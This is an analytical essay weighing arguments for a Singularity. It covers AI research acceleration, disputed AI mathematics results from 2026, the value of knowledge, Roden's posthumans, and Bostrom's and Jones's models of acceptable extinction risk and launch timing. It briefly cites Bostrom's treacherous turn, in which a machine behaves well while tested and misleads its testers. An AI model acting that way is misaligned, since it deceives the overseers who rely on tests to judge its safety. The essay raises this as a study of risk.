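*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates the pace by compressing the hundred years after 1925 into ten. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the Moon less than four years later.

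*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. It measures AI effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The estimate combines two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Once AI effort matches human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI effort does.

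Progress would grow more slowly than research effort. As a field advances, each step takes more effort, as in Thorstad's example of chipmaking, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so large. Growing at 4 per cent a year, human research effort would be about 50 times its present size in a century. Suppose that progress needs all of this growth just to keep its present pace. Making the same progress ten times as fast would then take about 500 times today's effort by the end of the decade, and more if researchers duplicate work.

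In their conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in total, in the decade after it matches human effort. Under their model, this growth would bring more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

But research also needs experiments, equipment and time. Suppose thinking takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half. Even instantaneous thinking would only double the project's speed. Faster thinking could make a project ten times as fast only if thinking took at least 90 per cent of the time, or if better thinking also reduced the time spent on experiments.

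MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it would. With so much thinking available, people could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing a few excellent experiments. AI could also reanalyse old data, and simulations could replace some laboratory work. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. To be careful, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort, which is a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario.

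The point about averages is correct, but it is little help to someone who wants progress in a particular field. A patient waiting for a drug trial to finish gains nothing from a century of progress in number theory. The allowance for experiments is also a guess. If some trials have to run for five years, more thought cannot shorten them.

The argument also doesn't show that people need a Singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance that AI research would set off accelerating improvement in AI software, but their conservative scenario doesn't assume it. Very large numbers of AIs doing research, none much more intelligent than the best humans, might therefore deliver most of the scientific benefit. It is less clear whether people could stay in control. They would not think any faster during the accelerated decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to living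 through a century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The two want people to prepare for such a decade, and do not offer it as a reason to hurry.

### What AI contributed to science in 2026

If abundant thinking speeds up research, mathematics should be among the first fields to benefit, because most of it needs no laboratory. This is roughly what has happened. In July 2025, the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

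Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI adds to knowledge. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, included solutions to two of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing that work. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

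Much larger claims followed. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model the company began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial OpenAI product.

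The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures too, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, other mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem the model is bad at.

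OpenAI supplied some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied the Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

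On 26 October OpenAI announced a further result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month while they checked it. After they released it, a blog post called *The Shepherds Release the Flock* accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt. The company had described part of the material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, but the post objected that it contained no Higgs field, which that model requires. This is one hostile reading, but it shows why a correct proof might establish less than its announcement suggests.

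There is less evidence of discoveries by AI outside mathematics. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, September 2026) reported what may be a discovery in biology. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

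Who gets the credit matters here for more than fairness. If people had already done most of the work on the enzyme system, the AI brought the discovery forward by perhaps a few months, and it should not count as one they would have missed without AI.

The events of 2026 are good evidence that AI can produce mathematical results very quickly, but much weaker evidence that science as a whole is speeding up. Mathematicians still have to read the results, work out which matter and correct mistakes, and they read no faster than before. Human reading may become a bottleneck in mathematics, as drug trials are in medicine.

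### Whose knowledge counts

W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued that knowledge is valuable for its own sake by comparing two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the universe whose people understood far more about nature and its laws was better. Many mathematicians feel similarly about their subject. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians, describes mathematics as an expression of the human spirit that stands on its own as an object of inquiry, as well as being useful to science.

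Ross's example concerns what people understand, so it does not show that an unread theorem has any value. Someone who values knowledge as an end might value any mind's understanding of a truth, or only human understanding. They also have to decide how much it is worth for humans to know *that* something is true without knowing *why*. For example, a person who trusts a computer's check of a proof can learn that a theorem is true without following any of the steps.

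The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang explored the difference in a one-page story for the journal *Nature*. *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (Chiang, 2000) is written as an editorial from a future in which "metahumans", whose parents chose gene therapy for them when they were embryos, do all the original science. Metahumans share their findings by direct transfer from brain to brain, a method ordinary people cannot use. Human journals have received no report of original research for 25 years. They print translations of metahuman work, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

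Some of the scientists in the story have left the field. The rest interpret metahuman work by deciphering old papers, taking apart metahuman devices to find the principles behind them, and studying metahuman laboratories from a distance. For example, they observe a particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a neutrino detector that is also a metahuman device they do not fully understand. Critics compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools are readily available. The editorial argues that people aren't competing with metahumans, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. It also suggests that human scientists might look for things metahumans would not think of, such as a way for living people to upgrade their minds.

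If understanding is equally good in any mind, Chiang's world is a scientific triumph. Someone who cares only about human understanding might still prefer it to a world without metahumans, because people may learn more by deciphering metahuman papers than they would ever have discovered alone. But they have certainly lost the chance to discover something first. How serious that loss is depends on how much of the value of science lies in making discoveries rather than in understanding them.

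AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of mathematicians, points to the long-standing norm that mathematicians should understand the arguments they publish, check them and take responsibility for them. A person can now prompt a machine for a proof and be unable to do any of these things. The group considers human understanding of paramount importance, and has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. At a meeting in OpenAI's offices in August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he saw a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

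Readers have had trouble with the October manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But these papers may be hard to follow only because they are badly written, which a better writer, human or machine, could fix. Chiang's scientists have a worse problem, because the ideas themselves are too difficult for them. Nothing published in 2026 shows that AI has found a proof that no human could ever understand.

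Knowledge can also be out of reach because its owner withholds it. In late October British mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss this danger. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that Clay Mathematics Institute president Martin Bridson feared that companies would hoard knowledge behind paywalls. He accepted that some secrets are legitimate, such as a method for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to a fund that gives researchers access to the companies' models. If knowledge has final value because of what it does for the people who have it, a discovery that only a few people have realises little of that value.

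Even if knowledge is worth having for its own sake, it is not obviously worth hurrying for. A mathematical truth will still be true in three hundred years, and people may be able to reach it by a slower and safer route. Delay would deprive some people of knowledge, since a physicist who dies next year will never learn the answer to a question settled in fifty years. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent all later human understanding, including everything people would have discovered on their own. Someone who values human knowledge very highly therefore has a strong reason to avoid extinction, and that reason may outweigh the promise of faster discovery from a Singularity.

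### The Singularity as an experiment

The philosopher David Roden offers a different argument, that people need to create a new kind of being to find out whether its existence is good. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) is about posthumans, descendants of present humans that have ceased to be human through technical change. The descent need not be biological, so an artificial intelligence could count.

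He begins with a dilemma. People whose technology may lead to posthumans seem obliged to judge beforehand whether that would be good. But posthumans might be so different from us that nobody could judge this. They might not even experience themselves as having a life that can go better or worse. Ignoring the question would still be irresponsible, since some posthuman worlds might be wonderful and others might have no humans.

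Roden defines posthumans by their independence rather than by the loss of some human essence, because essences seem to play no part in scientific explanations of how species arise. Humans, their languages, cities, farm animals and telephones form one system, which he calls the Wide Human. Each part depends on the rest; a telephone, for example, cannot build or power itself. A part becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to function and reproduce outside this system. In his later book *Posthuman Life* (2014), he describes such beings as having gone feral, since they may acquire purposes that no human gave them.

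This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. The rest of the case goes roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest in evaluating the posthumans that their technology might produce.
2. The morally important features of posthumans would emerge only as the process ran, so nobody could work them out in advance.
3. Once posthumans exist, people may be able to understand and evaluate them.
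4. So people have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

Step 2 relies on diachronic emergence. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the starting state. The only way to discover the property is to let the process run. Once someone has observed it, they can predict the same result from the same causes.

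Roden supports step 3 by arguing that even strange beings might be understandable. The technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries, such as beings able to think both in human sentences and in whatever form posthumans use. Posthumans might also separate from humans slowly or incompletely, as can happen when one species splits into two.

The last step is the weakest. Setting fire to a house may be the only certain way to find out how it burns, but the owner's interest in knowing this is hardly a reason to do it. Roden considers a similar objection based on the precautionary principle, which requires anyone who proposes a potentially disastrous activity to show that it will not go badly wrong. Step 2 implies that nobody could show this beforehand. He replies that the strictest version of the principle would forbid nearly every decision about technology, including a decision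 to give one up. A more moderate version would require people to watch for evidence of danger, but he argues that this evidence will become available only when the technology is almost able to produce posthumans, so people have to develop it to that point.

This reply supports research up to the point where posthumans become possible, but it does not show that anyone should then create them. People would know that they could create posthumans but not whether doing so would be good, and they could still refuse.

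The results of the experiment may also be hard to interpret. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what ordinary humans would see if a society of software minds went through an intelligence explosion. If the society turned a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, humans could at first record the explosion and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only coarse physical properties, such as temperature. The software minds would have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. If the society instead kept taking over more matter, humans would have to flee and might eventually have nowhere left to go. Hutter concludes that outsiders would never witness infinite intelligence in either case, although they might see intelligence increase up to a point. A human might have to join the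 software society to learn the result, and could then no longer judge it from outside.

### What the result would be worth

Decision theorists measure what an experiment contributes to a decision by its *value of information*. This is the expected value of the best choice after learning the result, minus the expected value of the best choice now. If *U*(*a*, *s*) is the value of choosing *a* when the world is in state *s*, then

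value of information = E[max *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*U*(*a*, *s*)].

In both terms, "max" picks the best available choice *a*, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Their order differs because in the first term a person learns the state before choosing, while in the second they choose without knowing it.

Suppose that a Singularity has an even chance of being worth +100 or −100, and that going without one is worth 0. Someone who must choose now has an expected value of 0 whether they pursue it or not. If they could instead try it and return to where they started without losing anything, they would keep the 100 if the result was good and go back to 0 if it was bad. The expected value of the trial is therefore ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

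If nobody can undo the result, the expected value is ½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0. People learn as much as before, but too late to help them choose, so the information adds nothing to the expected value of the gamble.

In intermediate cases, where people have a probability *r* of being able to undo a bad result, the trial is worth 50*r*. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −100, a fully reversible trial is still worth 50, because people can undo the loss, but an irreversible one is worth −450. To break even, people would need a 90 per cent chance of being able to undo the damage.

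A safe but imperfect test may be better than the experiment itself. Suppose researchers study a confined system and reach a verdict that is right with probability *q*, both when a Singularity would be good and when it would be bad. If they go ahead only after a favourable verdict, and the stakes are again +100 and −100, the expected value is 100*q* − 50.

| What people do first | Expected value |
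|---|---|
| Choose with no further information | 0 |
| Run a trial that they can always undo | 50 |
| Run a trial that they can undo half the time | 25 |
| Run a trial that they can never undo | 0 |
| Use a safe test that is right 80 per cent of the time | 30 |

Roden would doubt that any such test could be 80 per cent reliable, because he thinks the important features appear only in the real process. A machine that made Bostrom's treacherous turn would also mislead the testers. When *q* is one half, the test is no better than a coin toss and is worth 0. But a test only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth more than an irreversible trial.

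Doubt about whether the outcome will be good makes going ahead less attractive, but it makes information more valuable. If people are already 90 per cent sure of a good outcome, going ahead has an expected value of 80, and a reversible trial raises this to 90. The information is then worth only 10, compared with 50 when the chances are even. People also learn less from a result they could predict. On average, the result of an even gamble carries 1 bit of information, while the result of a 90 per cent gamble carries about 0.47. So the less people can foresee about a Singularity, the more they would learn from having one, which may be part of its appeal to a curious person.

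If knowledge has final value, curiosity can decide a close case. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −100, and that a bad outcome would leave nobody alive to know the result. Let *k* be the value of simply knowing how the experiment turned out. At even odds, an irreversible trial is then worth ½*k*, which is more than 0. If the chance of a good outcome is 49 per cent, *k* must exceed about 4 for the trial to be worthwhile. If the odds are even but the bad outcome is −1,000, *k* must exceed 900. Very few people would value the answer at nine times the whole benefit of a successful Singularity.

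The more a Singularity surprised people, the more they would learn from it, but because it is irreversible, they could not use that knowledge to decide whether to have one. Survivors might still use what they learned to decide how to live in the new world, if its more powerful minds left them any choice.

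## The welfare argument: longer and better lives

The welfare argument for a Singularity is that it would make people's lives longer, healthier and happier. People might risk a good deal to stay alive, though few would risk extinction to satisfy their curiosity. How much risk these benefits would justify depends on how large they would be, how many people would receive them, and whether people could get them more safely by waiting.

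### Kurzweil's abundance and Pearce's happiness

Ray Kurzweil makes some of the largest promises. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts the Singularity for 2045 and expects people to reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution, and end hunger and poverty. Genetic engineering would come first. Later, robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside, and machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule would make most things cheaply. Even without a complete cure for ageing, people could keep extending their lives once they reached "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of medical research adds more than a year to the time they have left.

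The philosopher David Pearce cares more about how life feels than how long it lasts. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People's moods tend to return to a usual level after good or bad events, and that level depends partly on their genes. Pearce would raise it. People's feelings would still vary with events, because pain and disappointment carry useful information, but they would range from good to wonderful. A burnt hand would still warn a person by making them feel less wonderful.

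Pearce's plan may not need a Singularity. Ordinary scientists already study the genes that affect pain and mood, and Pearce expects people who have improved their own biology to do more of the work than runaway machines. If he is right, there may be a safer route to his goal, contrary to premise 4 of the common argument.

Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if the person doesn't want or enjoy them. Pearce reasons mostly as a hedonist who puts the relief of suffering first. Kurzweil's reasoning fits more than one theory. He assumes that people want longer lives and more wealth, so these are good on a preference theory, but he also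 values knowledge and creativity in a way that fits an objective-list theory.

The theories disagree about some possible futures. Suppose a Singularity left everyone permanently content but with nothing to discover or decide. A hedonist would call this a success, while an objective-list theorist might call it a disaster. A preference theorist's judgment would depend on what people had wanted. Some people want to live in a world they understand, and a Singularity would frustrate that wish by definition.

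### The break-even risk

Counting years of life avoids some of these disputes. Let *L*₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the number they can expect with it if all goes well. Let *p* now be the probability that everyone dies at once when it arrives. Going ahead gives an expected (1 − *p*)*L*₁ years, which is more than *L*₀ as long as *p* is below

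*p** = 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with this comparison. He considers only people alive now, leaving out future generations and any artificial minds whose welfare might matter. World life expectancy is about 73 years and half the world's people are younger than about 30, so he sets *L*₀ at 40. For *L*₁ he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, although half of all people would die within about 970. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

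The break-even risk would be 98.6 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good, and 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made them no better.

The first figure is so high because the average person would lose 40 years if superintelligence failed and gain 1,360 if it succeeded. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He notes that about 170,000 people already die every day.

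Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, and his later models add much that this one omits. One problem is that an average does not show who lives and who dies. He notes that *p* could also stand for the expected share of people who die. In that case, a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would pass the test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

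Another problem is that an extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. To allow for this, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life is roughly proportional to its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin toss. But 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, so the break-even risk falls only to about 93 per cent.

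Some people think life after about 70 adds little. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness, loneliness and poor prospects, which successful medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Why going ahead need not mean going ahead now

The break-even formula compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People might also launch it later, when it is safer.

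Suppose that the risk today is 20 per cent and that a person has a 10 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year wait. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If safety research lowers the risk to 5 per cent during the wait, waiting gives 0.9 × 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,197 years, so it is better to wait. If the risk falls only to 15 per cent, waiting gives 1,071 years, so it is better to launch now. Counting the years that people live during the wait would add nearly ten to each of the last two figures, but would not change which choice is better in either case.

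Bostrom treats the launch date as a continuous choice. People die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after it. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *r*. The expected remaining life from a launch at time *t* is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the long life that would follow. The best time to launch is

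*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon finishes its work. They are also usually short when it is very slow, because people would die while waiting for little improvement.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, further assumptions change the best wait considerably:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year | Risk starts at 80% and falls by a hundredth each year |
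|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The waits in the first row are probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people would die during the wait. With *m*₀ at 1 in 40, about 22 per cent of people would die within ten years. Launching at 20 per cent risk would then be better than waiting ten years, even if waiting removed the risk entirely. But at 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. The average person may have 40 years left, but people mostly die towards the end of that time, not at an even rate. If *m*₀ is 1 per cent, the formula's best wait in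 the first case rises from 8 months to more than eight years.

Bostrom's fuller model divides the time before a launch into two phases. Until a superintelligence exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once one exists, he expects them to make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to full use.

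This plan relies on people being able to pause when the time comes. Bostrom says that whichever company is now ahead leads by only a few months, so it could not pause alone for long. The system must also remain harmless while researchers study it, and his earlier work on the treacherous turn gives reason to doubt that good behaviour during this period would prove much. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, governments might exempt their armed forces, or faster computers might accumulate during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards.

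### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a different conclusion when he counted future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if they were biological humans, each second of delay in settling those stars would lose the potential for about a hundred trillion lives.

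The stars will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of the happy life that is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. If a billion good years lie ahead, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of their value. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one part in a hundred million. Bostrom calculated that a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who wants the greatest total of happy life should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

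Even that person should not wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose that other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk from superintelligence is just under 1 per cent and another year's wait would reduce it by only about as much as it adds to the risk from other threats. For people who count only their own remaining years, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months at the same rate of safety progress.

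The two calculations differ mainly over whether failing to create a happy person is a loss. *Astronomical Waste* counts it as one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and never existing harms no one. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this view for the sake of analysis. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible one.

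Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the paper leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and counting only their own years of life misses both wishes. On a preference theory of welfare, the human future therefore matters to people alive now, even if future people have no claims. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that many also want their parents to live longer, which is a reason to hurry. Another commenter doubted that people care strongly about the distant future, since they are having fewer children and nearly all political debate is about people now alive. That concern needn't be very strong to matter, however, if the alternative is to lose that future altogether.

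In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads the 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the paper implies no particular policy. Its numbers support moving quickly in some cases, but only if one accepts its assumptions about whose lives count.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Kurzweil promises wealth as well as long life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) modelled how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

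In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by *g* = 10 per cent but carries a probability *δ* = 1 per cent of killing everyone. People should continue until another year's growth is no longer worth its risk. This point depends on *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption *c*. If *u*(*c*) is the welfare a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption, then

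*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*).

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. The best stopping point is where *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, which is 10 here.

How soon people reach this point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number that Jones calls *γ*. When *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, so people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* = 2, Jones's figures give *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, with present consumption set at 1. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so people should stop using the AI after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

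Jones chose the yearly risk only for illustration, and the results are very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once even when *γ* = 1.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the technology. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

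| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* = 2, infinite wealth would raise welfare from 6 to 7. If there were no growth without AI, that gain would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Jones's figure is half that, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring part of the gain without AI.

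In this model, longer life makes far more difference than wealth. Each addition to a person's wealth improves their welfare less than the one before, but a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from a discount for its distance in time. Kurzweil's case relies mostly on medicine, because the abundance he predicts would justify only a small risk by itself if *γ* is 2 or more, which Jones thinks more plausible for such large gains.

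Jones's results change again when people care more about the distant future. If AI brings only wealth, the greatest acceptable risk falls towards zero, since people would be risking an enormous future for a limited gain. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation would benefit too. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

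The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's calculation compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it. If people can have the same long lives later at less risk, future generations lose very little from a delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until people have made the risk as low as they can.

People can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from how much Americans value their own safety. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average income. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of national income a year to prevent it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if the welfare of future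 generations is ignored. The concern for living people that makes superintelligence attractive therefore also supports spending heavily on its safety.

### Could superintelligence deliver these benefits?

All of these models assume that a successful superintelligence would do what its supporters hope. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, disputes this assumption. It criticizes the proposal to build AI faster and accept more climate damage in the meantime, in the hope that a superintelligence will repair it.

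The chapter argues that intelligence is not one quantity that a machine can simply have more of. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their different lives, and a machine might excel at language without having the other abilities that human problems require. This leads to a dilemma:

1. A mind that was supreme in every respect might solve any soluble problem. But nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to help with something as urgent as climate change.
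2. A more limited machine is likelier to arrive in time. But its designers might unknowingly leave out the very ability that a solution requires.

Ending poverty or stopping climate change also takes more than cleverness, because large numbers of people would have to act against their short-term interests, and a better plan might not persuade them. The chapter adds that a machine would need the freedom to set its own goals to find solutions people had missed, and some of those goals might be bad for people. It concludes that superintelligence is much more likely to fail than to solve these problems, and that the risk of trying is unacceptable.

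The point about cooperation is a strong objection to promises about poverty and the climate, but a weaker one to promises about disease, because a drug can cure a patient without first changing the behaviour of billions of people. The doubts about machine ability draw on the weaknesses of systems from 2024 and earlier. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make some of these doubts less convincing, although proving theorems is still a long way from treating ageing.

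Someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers could reply that a small chance of success is enough. If an attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence in time, and launching it then carried a 20 per cent risk, the attempt would still add about 0.01 × (1,120 − 40) = 10.8 expected years to each life, before counting any other drawbacks. According to the chapter, however, claims of such enormous benefits rest on assumptions that border on wishful thinking. This reply depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years, for which there is very little evidence.

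Even if people can live that long, medicine might get them there without superintelligence. One commenter on LessWrong complained that Bostrom had modelled many rates of safety progress but had not estimated the chance of such a medical breakthrough. Bostrom does say that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a safe superintelligence. Their risk of dying in those 50 years would be no greater than their risk over less than ten years at present death rates. Faster progress in ordinary medicine, which narrower AI systems may be able to help with, would therefore weaken the case for hurrying.

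### Who would get the extra years?

The average of 1,400 years applies only to people who get the treatment. If a person is certain not to get it, *L*₁ equals *L*₀ and the break-even risk is zero. If they have a 10 per cent chance of treatment and otherwise live as long as before, *L*₁ is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the break-even risk is 25 per cent.

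Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favour a shorter wait. In Jones's simple model, poorer people would also accept more risk in exchange for growth. But poor people may be the least likely to receive expensive treatments. Bostrom leaves open how the benefits would be shared, so his argument supports hurrying for their sake only if they would get a fair share. A healthy young person would do better to wait, but could not opt out of somebody else's launch.

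Some commenters on LessWrong feared a much worse outcome than exclusion, in which a few powerful people who control a superintelligence use it to dominate everyone else forever. One reply was that machines better than people at all work would remove the economic reason for servitude. Others answered that some rulers enjoy dominance for its own sake, and that their victims would be unable to resist.

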